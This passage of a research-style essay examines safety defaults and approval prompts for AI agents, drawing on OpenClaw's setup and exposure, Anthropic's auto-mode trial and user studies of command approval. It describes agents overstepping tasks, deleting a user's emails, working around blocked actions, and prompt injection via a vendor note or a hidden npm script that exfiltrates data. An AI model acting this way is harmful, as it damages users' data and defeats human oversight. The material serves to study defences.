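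Microsoft refused to let users exempt programs from its permission prompts, although they had been asking since Vista's test versions. Russinovich conceded that constant clicking was aggravating, but feared that programmers would have their installers exempt their own products instead of fixing them. Allow rules for AI agents could similarly reduce the pressure on toolmakers. If a tool that requests too much access interrupts every customer, its maker has a reason to request less, but that reason weakens once customers save a rule that silences the prompt. Nobody has shown that makers of agent tools would respond as Windows programmers did.

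Russinovich acknowledged that the silent approvals also allowed malware to gain administrator rights without a prompt by injecting code into a trusted Windows program. He considered this no worse than Vista, where malware could hijack a change that the user had approved. Even without administrator rights, malware can steal or delete all of a user's data. An AI agent with its user's ordinary rights can do the same damage, and a prompt that appears only for changes to the system would not prevent it.

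### Which defaults lasted

UAC's original default lasted less than three years, while MongoDB's local-only default, introduced in 2017, is still in place. The MongoDB setting doesn't inconvenience programmers whose application runs on the same computer as the database, and anyone else only has to change it once.

Microsoft's macro block has also lasted, though it can badly disrupt work, while a UAC prompt takes one click to approve. Microsoft halted the rollout in July 2022 and resumed it that month with clearer instructions, after reviewing customer feedback, according to AskWoody's *Microsoft rolls out macro blocking again*. In 2026, an Excel user posted *How do I get Microsoft to stop blocking the macros* on the company's support forum. The file had no "Unblock" box to tick, and adding its source to the trusted sites hadn't helped.

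The difference seems to be how often people run into the control, which may matter more than the effort it takes each time. Few Office users regularly need macros from an outside file, so the block can be hard to get past without troubling most of them. UAC took little effort each time, but at first it interrupted half of all sessions. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on a few famous cases, and companies that quietly drop a cautious default seldom publish figures about it.

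Cautious defaults may work better against an AI agent's mistakes than they did against criminals. Criminals switched from macros to disk images because they were determined to get in, whereas an agent that misreads a request isn't trying to work against its user. The exception is an agent that looks for another way to finish a task after an action is blocked, since it can get around a default much as the criminals did.

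## Does a difficult setup keep out the people most at risk?

A difficult installation stops some people from ever running an agent, but it prevents harm only if the people who give up are the ones who would have been harmed by using it. Installation tests how much someone wants the agent and whether they can follow technical instructions or find somebody who can. It doesn't test whether they would expose their passwords or connect an inbox they can't restore, which are mistakes a developer might hope it would prevent.

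### What a hurdle selects for

Economists have studied the same problem in welfare programmes, where they call a deliberate hurdle an ordeal. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982), Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued that a government can sometimes do more for the poor by making aid tiresome to claim. A long queue wastes everyone's time, but if people who don't need the aid value their time more, they stay away, and the government can give more to those who remain. The argument depends on the ordeal deterring those people rather than the ones who need the aid.

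*Self-Targeting* (2016), by Vivi Alatas and colleagues, reports an experiment in 400 Indonesian villages where the government was expanding a cash programme for very poor families. In half of the villages, officials screened households automatically, using a test based on assets such as housing and possessions. In the other half, people had to travel to a registration site and apply before taking the same test. The families who received the money were poorer in the villages where people had to apply, with consumption per person about a fifth lower.

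Alatas and colleagues also made applying harder in some villages, for instance by moving the registration site farther away, but this did not further improve the targeting. Their model of people's decisions suggests that the basic requirement to go to the registration site had worked because better-off households mostly stayed at home, expecting to fail the asset test. Software installation usually has no such test, and anyone who completes it has a working agent.

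In *Take-Up and Targeting* (2019), Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo studied the effect of removing hurdles for about 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food assistance but didn't receive it. Over nine months, 6% of the control group enrolled, compared with 11% of those who received a letter telling them they probably qualified and 18% of those who were also offered help with the application. People who enrolled because of the letters or the help had higher incomes and were less sick than those who enrolled unaided. So the paperwork had tended to keep out less needy people, roughly as intended, although they were probably entitled to the money too.

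Other hurdles deter people who should get through. Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li's *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019) examined closures of US Social Security offices, where staff help people apply for disability benefits. After a closure, applications in the surrounding area fell by 10% but the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%, so the closures had put off many people who would have qualified. The effects were largest for applicants with little education and moderately severe conditions.

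The people who give up on a difficult agent setup may not be the ones most at risk. Suppose 1,000 people want an agent. Two hundred of them have a 10% chance of a serious loss and the other 800 have a 1% chance, so about 28 losses are likely in all. A setup that turns away half of the high-risk group and nobody else prevents 10 losses and loses the developer 100 users. A setup that turns away half of everyone prevents 14 losses but loses 500 users, 400 of whom were at little risk. If skilled people are the ones who connect agents to company databases and payment accounts, a setup that stops only beginners may not prevent the largest losses. Summer Yue, the alignment director whose agent deleted her emails, could have completed almost any technical setup.

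### What OpenClaw's creator intended

OpenClaw, the agent Yue was using, is the best-documented case of an agent that was hard to set up but in enormous demand. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, built the first version in November 2025. He says in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw* that for a long time the only way to install it was to copy the source code, build the program from it and start it from a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands.

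Some commentators treat the difficulty as a safety measure. *Peter Steinberger*, from AIchemist Vaults' notes on the AI industry, states that Steinberger deliberately made installation harder so that people who aren't developers couldn't easily run a tool with access to their whole system. It doesn't quote him saying so.

Judging by its creator's own explanations, OpenClaw's difficult setup looks more like a by-product of a hobby project than a deliberate barrier. In an interview with OpenAI, which Wallstreetcn's *The Father of OpenClaw* (2026) reproduces in translation, he connects the unusual installation with letting the agent change itself. With the source code on the user's disk, the agent could read how it worked and rewrite the parts its owner disliked. He also says he wants to balance making something his mother could install with making something fun to tinker with. According to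 OpenClaw Tutorials' *OpenClaw Interview*, a transcript of another conversation, he began making installation easier for other people in January 2026, just as the project was taking off.

He did try to keep beginners out by warning them. He told friends who wanted the agent that they didn't yet understand its risks. He wrote, "Most non-techies should not install this. It's not finished," according to the newsletter AI with Remy. As the project grew, newcomers to its chat server asked him what a terminal was, and he answered that anyone who had to ask shouldn't use the agent. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that they installed it anyway.

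By 30 January more than 114,000 people had starred the project on GitHub, a way of bookmarking it. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, Willison (2026) called the adoption "incredible", especially given the friction of setting it up. Stars don't measure installations, though. Some people surely tried to set it up and gave up, but nobody knows how many. Still, the setup failed to keep out the group Steinberger was most worried about, since people in that group were asking him questions.

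### Installers for hire

In China, people could avoid the difficult setup by having someone else do it. *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026) reports that on a Friday in March 2026, nearly 1,000 people, including students, retirees and office workers, queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have engineers from its cloud division install OpenClaw on their laptops. Others paid an engineer 500 yuan, about $72, to come and install it. China's big cloud companies adopted OpenClaw or something derived from it, and Tencent, MiniMax and Moonshot all released their own similar agents.

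The queue was an ordeal in Nichols and Zeckhauser's sense. The people in it had shown that they wanted the agent a great deal, but not whether they could run it safely.

Paid installers did more to weaken the hurdle. Without them, a person installs the agent if its value to them, *v*, is greater than *c*, the effort of working through the setup, valued in money. When someone offers to do the work for a price *p*, the person installs if *v* is greater than the smaller of *c* and *p*. Experts have a low *c* and still do the setup themselves, while beginners have a high *c* and hire help. A market in installation therefore undoes the screening for the people a hard setup was supposed to stop, and making the setup harder can't deter anyone willing to pay the going rate.

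Free instructions have much the same effect. A tutorial from Datawhale, a Chinese community that publishes learning materials, explains in a sentence what a terminal is and how to open one, then gives a single line to paste that downloads OpenClaw and the software it depends on and starts a configuration wizard. A beginner can follow it without learning what it means to let an agent read their email while strangers can send them messages. The blog post *Who is OpenClaw for?* similarly complains that people technical enough to follow the steps often can't judge the security consequences of what they have installed.

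The installer does contain a warning. BitLaunch, a hosting company, describes a screen headed "I understand this is powerful and inherently risky", where the user has to choose "Yes" to continue. The company's guide recommends reading the security advice above it, presumably because many people don't. In NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent*, users also have to read and accept a disclaimer before they continue. When an engineer does the installing, the person who chooses "Yes" may not be the person who will use the agent.

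Help with setup can lower the risk of a bad configuration even while it lets in more inexperienced people. Tencent's engineers may have explained the risks to the people in the queue, and a competent installer will probably choose safer settings than a beginner working alone. BitLaunch steers its readers to "QuickStart" because it uses safe defaults. But installers are paid to get the agent working, and they are gone by the time the owner connects a bank account to it.

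Official attitudes were mixed. Amid the enthusiasm for OpenClaw, Shenzhen's Longgang district offered grants of up to 10 million yuan to one-person companies, and Wuxi offered up to 5 million for OpenClaw projects in robotics and industry. People who take a default setting as a recommendation would surely see a government grant or help from a Tencent engineer the same way. But in the same week as the rush to install OpenClaw at Baidu's Beijing headquarters, Bloomberg reported that the authorities had warned government agencies and state-owned companies against putting it on work devices.

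Sellers soon began charging to remove OpenClaw too. Cao and Jiang report in *China's OpenClaw users paid to install viral AI agent* that "Uninstall OpenClaw" became a trending search on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace. One seller in Shanghai charged 299 yuan, about $44, and had completed more than ten removals. These sales show that some owners couldn't remove a program that had access to their files and accounts, though they are too few to prove mass regret. A setup that required those owners to install the program alone would probably have kept them out. Meanwhile, a research institute under China's industry ministry began drafting standards for such agents, including permissions that users can manage.

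### How many agents strangers could reach

The easiest harm to count from outside is exposure, where an owner leaves the agent's control page open to the internet. Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of such pages. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a later report by the internet-scanning company Censys, reports 21,639 exposed installations on 31 January 2026, up from around 1,000 less than a week before.

Censys searched its scan data for web pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", after two of the project's earlier names. This finds control pages that a stranger can reach, but most of those Censys saw still required a token, a long secret that works like a password, before anyone could use them. The count leaves out pages with other titles and people who reached their agent through a protected tunnel. The project was spreading very fast that week, so the twentyfold rise isn't evidence that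 owners were becoming more careless.

Other figures are hard to compare with this one. OpenClaw Hub's *Security Checklist*, an anonymous guide from about the same time, reports at least 1,987 installations detected on the public internet. In March a Chinese cybersecurity expert said publicly that China had 40% of the world's OpenClaw-linked internet assets, but six weeks earlier Censys had found the largest share in the United States. The Chinese boom may explain the difference, or the two may have counted different things.

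Sources also disagree about whose fault the exposure was. According to the Security Checklist, OpenClaw accepts connections from any network by default. If so, beginners who kept the defaults would have been in danger from the start. According to Censys, the program by default listens only on the loopback address, which other machines cannot reach.

The project's documentation mostly supports Censys. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* gives loopback as the default and says to use the wider settings only with a password or token and a real firewall. An earlier version of the security policy said not to put the control page on the public internet. A later edit, preserved in OpenClaw's *docs*, explicitly recommended staying on loopback and named it as the default.

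One exception may be the source of the confusion. Many people run server software in a container, a sealed package that holds a program and everything it needs. According to OpenClaw, when the program detects that it is in a container and the owner hasn't chosen an address, it listens on all available addresses. Some such setting is hard to avoid, because a program that accepted connections only from inside its container would be unreachable even from the machine hosting it. The owner still has to publish the container's port, the numbered channel through which other machines connect. But traffic to a published port can bypass the host's usual firewall rules, according to the documentation, so an owner may wrongly think the firewall is protecting the agent.

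A proxy, a program that forwards web traffic, can also undo a local-only default. If it runs on the same computer as the agent, a remote request appears to come from that computer. OpenClaw now checks for signs of a proxy and no longer automatically trusts those connections.

An owner who ran the agent on an ordinary laptop and changed nothing was not exposed. Most people in Censys's count had to do something extra to end up there, such as rent a server, publish a port or change the address. At least 30% of the installations it found were on Alibaba's cloud, though Censys thinks its own view of the internet inflates that share. This suggests that many exposed owners were fairly capable, or were following a guide by someone who was. That is an inference, because Censys couldn't see who they were. If it is right, a harder installation would have been aimed at complete beginners with laptops,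 who were already safe from this particular harm, rather than at the hobbyists who were exposed because they knew just enough to put the agent on a server.

The reports of exposure exasperated Steinberger at first. He said he had been "screaming in the docs" that people shouldn't do this. He had left the option in for people with unusual networks, but eventually accepted that he couldn't stop others from using it badly. He brought in a security specialist and set out to support those uses more safely.

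The current documentation describes protections tied to specific risky settings. The program refuses connections if the owner hasn't set up a way to check who is connecting. Setup creates a token even for an agent that only its own computer can reach, and the program won't start with a blank password or one copied from a published example. A security audit command lists dangerous settings that the owner has switched on. Someone who never opens the agent to a network barely notices these protections. An engineer hired to install the agent can't skip the check on blank passwords, but can still keep a copy of the password.

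### The project lowers its own hurdle

OpenClaw's developers have since decided that the difficult setup was a fault. They began work on version 2.0, released in August 2026, by simplifying installation. According to OpenClaw, the new setup looks for AI subscriptions and models already on the computer and leaves much of the configuration until after the first conversation. Installers that don't require a terminal came out for Windows in June and for macOS in September.

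The developers wanted to let in newcomers, including people with no interest in terminals, whom Steinberger had told to stay away. They had also heard that even experienced users were spending more than 30 minutes on setup, which OpenClaw calls "not the experience we want". The difficult setup had been slowing down the people most able to use the agent well, while a beginner could get past it by paying 500 yuan or pasting a command.

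The Windows and macOS apps now explain what the agent wants to access and why, and let the owner change the answer later. This gives owners some of the knowledge that the old setup assumed they already had. It is unclear how much of it they take in, and nobody has compared the damage suffered by people who used the terminal setup with that suffered by people who used the new installers.

Making a risky choice easier can also make it more common. In early 2026, Steinberger warned people against cheap or weak local models, which run on the owner's machine, because they were so vulnerable to prompt injection. The Windows installer now suggests a local model when it detects a powerful NVIDIA graphics card. Those models may well be better than the ones he had in mind, and running them locally keeps the owner's data on the machine. But a beginner who accepts the suggestion has no way to tell how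 vulnerable the model is to prompt injection.

### Google's one-day wait

The hurdle Google designed for installing unverified apps on Android phones works on a different principle. Google planned to require that all apps on certified Android phones, including those from outside its own store, come from developers who have verified their identity. The requirement was to start in September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. After hobbyists and independent app stores objected, Google promised a way for experienced users to install unverified apps. It set out the procedure in March 2026 and scheduled it for release that August.

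Under that design, the user first turns on developer mode in the phone's settings and confirms that nobody is coaching them. They then restart the phone and unlock it again. After waiting a day, they confirm the decision with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. They can then allow unverified apps for seven days or indefinitely, with a warning at each installation.

None of these steps takes much skill. They are meant to interrupt a fraud in which a caller persuades someone that their bank account is under attack and talks them through installing a malicious app. Restarting the phone ends the call and cuts off any remote access the scammer has. The day's wait removes the urgency and gives the victim time to ring the bank or mention the call to a relative.

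Google's one-day wait solves the problem that defeated OpenClaw's setup. A helper can type commands for a beginner but cannot make a day pass faster, and here the helper is the attacker. Experts and beginners both wait one day, once, so the burden is about the same for each. In terms of ordeal theory, Google chose a burden that falls much more heavily on a fraud that depends on haste than on someone who wants an unusual app.

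A patient scammer can get around the waiting period by calling again the next day. A user who has allowed unverified apps indefinitely won't have to wait again if a scammer calls a year later. People can also avoid the wait by installing apps from a computer with Android's developer tools, though talking a frightened victim through that would be much harder. Google justified the procedure with an account of how scammers operate, not with trial results. Because the launch is staggered, researchers could compare losses to malicious apps in the first four countries with losses in similar countries where the rule arrives later. But they would struggle to separate the effect of the wait from that of identity checks on developers, which begin at the same time.

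A waiting period would help with some agent risks. If a caller were talking someone into giving an agent access to their savings, a day's delay before the access took effect could save the money. A delay might also have helped a few of the people in Shenzhen, who could have seen the official warnings before they had an agent on their laptops. It wouldn't help an owner who still doesn't know after a day that publishing a port lets strangers in. That owner needs a safe default, or a program that refuses to start without a proper password.

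## Do people catch dangerous actions when an agent asks for approval?

In tests of approval prompts, people have stopped from 14% to 66% of the actions they should have refused. The range probably comes largely from differences in how often dangerous actions came up, how plainly the prompt described them, and whether people were expecting them. Someone using a coding agent at work rarely sees a dangerous action and is usually thinking about something else, so the lower figures are probably closer to everyday experience.

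### Anthropic's trial

The lowest figure comes from a large trial of Claude Code, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and answered approval prompts as they appeared. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command was only text, so approving it did no harm.

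Testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they had refused.

These figures imply that the person and the reviewer both caught 137 commands and both missed 110. Adding a person's check to the reviewer's would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People were less likely to catch the commands the reviewer missed (about 5%) than those it blocked (15%).

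Testers caught about 17% of planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fading attention could explain the drop, but so could differences between the testers, since each saw only one planted command and the two figures therefore come from different people. Testers who click without reading get through more prompts, so they may have made up more of the later group.

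The testers may have been less careful than people are at work, because they had no code of their own to lose. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes two older studies of browser warnings that support this objection. In one, 53% of all 57 participants clicked through a security warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own login details did. In the other, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. The setting could explain many of the testers' misses, but probably not all of the gap between them and the reviewer. If half of the testers who approved the command would have refused it at work, people would still have caught only about 57%.

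The planted command may also have been unrelated to the tester's task, since the researchers changed only the text of a prompt. If so, a tester could have taken it for a glitch, but the reviewer would have had an easier job, because the reviewer checks whether actions fit the user's request. Anthropic's article doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious or odd they were.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want this result. It published the trial on 7 August 2026 to explain why auto mode would become the default for most subscribers a week later. Before the results came out, Cat Wu of Anthropic had told Willison that the main risks under auto mode were "far lower than the average human reviewer". That interest is a reason to want an independent repeat, particularly with developers working on their own projects.

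### What a 97% approval rate shows

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex, a problem it calls approval fatigue and had already described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

The explanation may be right, but the 97% figure is weak evidence for it. If 10 in every 1,000 prompts are dangerous, a user who refuses all 10 and 20 safe commands approves 97%, and so does a user who approves all 10 and refuses 30 safe commands. If dangerous prompts are much rarer than this, a user with perfect judgement would approve well over 97%. The approval rate depends mostly on how many of the agent's requests are safe, as it did when Windows Vista users approved about nine in ten of Microsoft's prompts.

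Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse the agent. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does. A programmer may reject a safe plan because they would rather solve the problem another way, while a command to run the tests leaves little room for such preferences.

### Two tests in which people did better

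*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) uses data from a browser game on the site Scale X, in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Over more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed one threat in three. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the game warned players to look for them, but 7% of players still approved everything.

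People also did fairly well with everyday tasks. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three permission designs in a study of 113 people from outside the software industry. In one design, 34 participants approved or denied every action during a simulated day of email and travel arrangements. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

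| Test | Who decided | Actions to refuse | What the prompt showed | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | A command | 13.6% |
| Wauters | Players in over 40,000 game runs | About 34% of commands | A command, below a log of the agent's work | About 66% |
| Yan | 34 people from outside the software industry | 39% of actions | A plain description | 59.6% |

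The tests differ in too many ways to show how much each difference matters, but some results within individual tests help. Players in the game missed 11.7% of blatantly destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk, and 35.0% of commands that overstepped the agent's task, such as one that displays the user's cloud passwords. They missed `npm run analyze` most often, at 64.7%. It looks routine, but it runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze", and here that script sent data to an outside server. The script's contents appeared in the log just above the prompt, but most players presumably didn't read it or didn't understand it in time.

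Yan's participants saw prompts that described actions in plain phrases such as "Read your private messages". Prompts from real coding agents are usually much harder to understand. Wang and colleagues found that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts uninformative prompts as a factor in 31 of the 290 reports it examined.

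Plain wording doesn't guarantee a refusal, because people may understand an unrequested action and welcome it. In Yan's study, 21% of participants let the agent announce their travels publicly, but 88% let it call the airport to confirm their flight. Yan counts that call as overreach because the task didn't include it, but many participants probably thought it was a good idea. The 59.6% figure may therefore understate how much overreach participants noticed.

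Yan's participants probably also did better because they had been alerted to what to look for. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked them whether an assistant should buy extras or read private messages without being told to, the same actions they were about to judge. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with a compromised agent and no hint that security was being tested. Only 8.6% noticed the attack.

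### Judgement and willingness to refuse

A high catch rate doesn't prove good judgement, because anyone can catch every threat by refusing every command. In Wauters's game, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of how well people tell dangerous commands from safe ones and how readily they refuse.

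In this theory, the hit rate is the share of dangerous actions that a person refuses, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe actions that they refuse. Each action gives the person some impression of danger. Dangerous actions make a stronger impression on average, but the impressions overlap, so a harmless deletion can look worse than a well-disguised theft. In the standard version, the impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for safe actions and one for dangerous ones. The person refuses any action whose impression exceeds a certain level, called the decision threshold.

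Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Someone who refuses safe and dangerous actions at the same rate has a *d′* of 0, whatever that rate is.

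In Yan's study, the participants who judged every action refused 59.6% of the overreach and 5.9% of the actions that the task required. Since *z*(0.596) is 0.24 and *z*(0.059) is −1.56, their *d′* is 0.24 + 1.56, or about 1.8. This figure is rough because it pools people who may have had different thresholds and counts every unrequested action as one they should have refused.

Suppose the same people become more reluctant to refuse but recognise danger as well as before. If they refuse only one safe action in 200, the formula gives a hit rate of 22%. If they refuse one in 1,000, it falls to 10%. Greater reluctance alone could therefore take them from catching most of the overreach to catching very little of it.

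We can't tell from Anthropic's trial whether the testers had poor judgement or were just extremely reluctant to refuse, because the article doesn't give their false alarm rate. They caught 13.6% of the planted commands. By the same calculation, they were as sensitive as Yan's participants if they refused about one safe command in 500, but their *d′* was only about 0.8 if they refused 3%, the overall rejection rate for permission prompts in ordinary use. The article also doesn't give the reviewer's false alarm rate on the testers' ordinary commands, which matters because a reviewer that blocked every command would have caught all the planted ones.

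Wauters's players often blocked safe commands. They blocked 45% of requests to clear out old build files, a common step before rebuilding a program, and blocked a harmless change to an internal software source 59% of the time. Refusing anything that looks odd makes sense in a game where a third of the commands are threats, but a programmer who did the same at work would get very little done.

### Why people miss rare dangers

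When danger is rare, a sensible person refuses less often. The best threshold depends on the odds that an action is safe and on the relative harm of the two possible mistakes. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and approving it does 1,000 times as much harm as refusing a safe one. For a person with a *d′* of 1.8, the threshold that minimizes expected harm is midway between the two curves. They would catch about 82% of the dangerous commands but also refuse 18% of the safe ones, which is more than 200 needless refusals for every danger they stopped. Few people would put up with that. A user who refuses less often gets more work done and will usually see nothing go wrong.

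People also look less carefully for things they seldom find. In 2005, the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in a simulated version of airport baggage screening (*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*). When the researchers cut the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of the targets instead of 7% (*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*).

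The usual explanation is that when most bags contain nothing, people learn to stop searching sooner and answer "absent" faster. Many misses happen because the person never looks at the target, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*. Some may happen because a person who has pressed the same key hundreds of times presses it again before they have finished looking.

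Even trained radiologists and airport screeners are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes. Targets are very rare in their real work. In North America, for example, breast screening finds about three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

Wolfe's team later tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that improved detection of rare targets was a series of short bursts in which targets were common and people were told whether they had answered correctly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that this remedy also increased false alarms, which suggests that at least part of the improvement came from people being more willing to report a target rather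 than better at recognising one.

Reading a one-line command differs from searching an image of a suitcase. The two tasks are most alike when the evidence is outside the command, as with the script behind `npm run analyze`. To catch that threat, a user has to stop and read the log. Most of Wauters's players missed it even though a third of their commands were threats, and someone whose last 500 commands were harmless has much less reason to read the log.

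Rarity probably does not explain all of the misses in Anthropic's trial. After 50 safe prompts, a tester faced a danger rate of about 2%, similar to Wolfe's rarest condition. But testers at that stage missed about 95% of the planted commands, compared with 30% in Wolfe's experiment. Wolfe's participants knew what they were looking for, while Anthropic's testers were working on a coding task and had not been told to look for dangerous commands.

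### How repetition wears down attention

People can stop paying attention to a prompt because they have seen it too often, even when danger is common. This habituation can begin before someone uses an agent. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed different versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Polite wording and buttons that made the choice sound voluntary reduced consent. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that years of compulsory licence screens had taught people to accept such boxes without thinking.

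*The Fog of Warnings* (2025) reports a similar effect in two field experiments and a brain-imaging study. People who were used to routine notifications also paid less attention to security warnings they had never seen before. A new user of an agent may therefore treat its first approval prompt like the cookie banners and update notices they are used to clicking away.

Brain imaging suggests that people start to habituate to security warnings almost at once. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to measure brain activity while people looked at warnings. Activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that, according to the abstract quoted in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (Schneier,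 2015). This drop doesn't necessarily mean that people make worse decisions, because they may need less effort to recognise a warning they already know.

Members of the same team then tested whether behaviour changes too. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) first scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. On average, their gaze settled on a warning 9.1 times on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight. They saw 260 images a day inside the scanner, far more than any phone or browser would show them.

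The second experiment was much closer to real use. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked apps on their own Android phones, seeing about five permission warnings each weekday. The researchers had told them to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as permission to delete their photos, and had tested them on the list. Students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% at the end. The rate fell less among students whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

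More than a third of the warnings were for risky permissions, and the students had passed a quiz on which permissions to refuse, so neither rarity nor ignorance can explain this decline. But the students may also have learned that nothing bad happened when they accepted a risky app, or grown tired of the study. All of these influences would act together when an agent asks for approval, because the prompts look alike, nearly all of them are harmless, and a mistaken approval may have no visible consequence for weeks.

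Vance and colleagues also summarise a 2013 experiment by Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues that closely resembles Anthropic's. Online workers clicked through the same dialog box many times in quick succession, and then its contents changed. Only 14% noticed immediately. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to a third. The tasks differed, so the closeness of 14% to Anthropic's 13.6% is a coincidence. Still, researchers who weren't selling a coding agent had already found that most people miss a change in a box they have learned to dismiss.

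### Browser warnings that people heeded

Akhawe and Felt found that people don't ignore every browser warning. They analysed 25.4 million warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox in May and June 2013, using data from people who had agreed to share it. These people were browsing normally, so the results avoid the artificial setting that weakens laboratory studies.

Most people turned back when their browser warned them about malware or phishing (fake sites that try to steal their details). Firefox users clicked through 7.2% of malware warnings and 9.1% of phishing warnings, while Chrome users clicked through 23.2% and 18.0%.

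Users were less cautious about SSL warnings, which appear when a browser can't confirm that a website is what it claims to be. Firefox users clicked through 33.0% of these and Chrome users 70.2%. Part of the difference arose because Firefox by default remembered a site the user had chosen to trust, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Nine visits to the same trusted site in Chrome could therefore add nine click-throughs to the total.

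False alarms probably explain much of the contrast between malware and SSL warnings. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct. SSL warnings often appeared because a harmless site had misconfigured its security certificate, a fault earlier research had found on a fifth of the thousand most popular sites using SSL. Clicking through to a familiar site may therefore be reasonable.

Chrome users also showed signs of habituation to SSL warnings. The most common error made up 56% of these warnings, and users clicked through 81.8% of the warnings for that error, about half within 1.7 seconds. Warnings about expired certificates were less common, and users clicked through 57.4% of them and took longer to do so. Frequency may not be the only reason for the difference, since an expired certificate often appears on a site that worked the week before, which makes the warning more surprising.

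Technical skill didn't reliably make people more careful. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may feel safer or be more curious about a blocked page. Many users of coding agents are programmers, who may well feel safer too.

Browser warnings had two advantages over an agent's approval prompts. A malware warning appeared only when there was a specific reason to suspect the page, so the warning was good evidence of danger. An agent that asks before every command interrupts the user whether or not anything is wrong. Browser warnings were also easy to follow, because users could often find what they needed on another page. Refusing an agent's command delays the work the user asked for, and if the command was safe, the user gains nothing from the delay.

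## Can approval prompts be designed so that people still think?

Better prompts help people refuse more of the dangerous actions an agent proposes, but the gains are modest and the prompts usually take more time. A designer can change what a prompt shows, when it appears, how much effort approval takes, and who decides that a prompt is needed. The studies testing these choices with agents are small, and most included far more bad actions than people would see in ordinary work.

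### What the prompt shows

A prompt can describe an action accurately and still leave out what makes it dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor and the file name looks ordinary, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can tell that sending it breaks the restriction.

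Hossain and colleagues designed a prompt for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. A monitor outside the agent records every tool call and tracks which files the agent built from which sources. The prompt quotes the user's original restriction and names the exact file and recipient. It also states the combined effect of the agent's actions in a sentence or two, for example that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user can open the records behind that statement. The prompt doesn't label the action a violation, so the user still has to judge whether it is one.

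The researchers tested four prompts on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per prompt. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, for a total of 960 decisions. The table's second-to-last column gives *d′* calculated from the pooled results.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | *d′* | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.3 | 16.3 s |
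| Plus exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.4 | 23.4 s |
| Plus the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.6 | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.8 | 33.2 s |

People who saw the ledger also refused more benign requests, so part of the improvement came from greater readiness to refuse. But they were also better at telling unsafe requests from benign ones. They refused 76% of the unsafe requests. By the same formula, people who saw the short description would have refused about 57% if they had been just as ready to refuse benign requests, with no better judgement.

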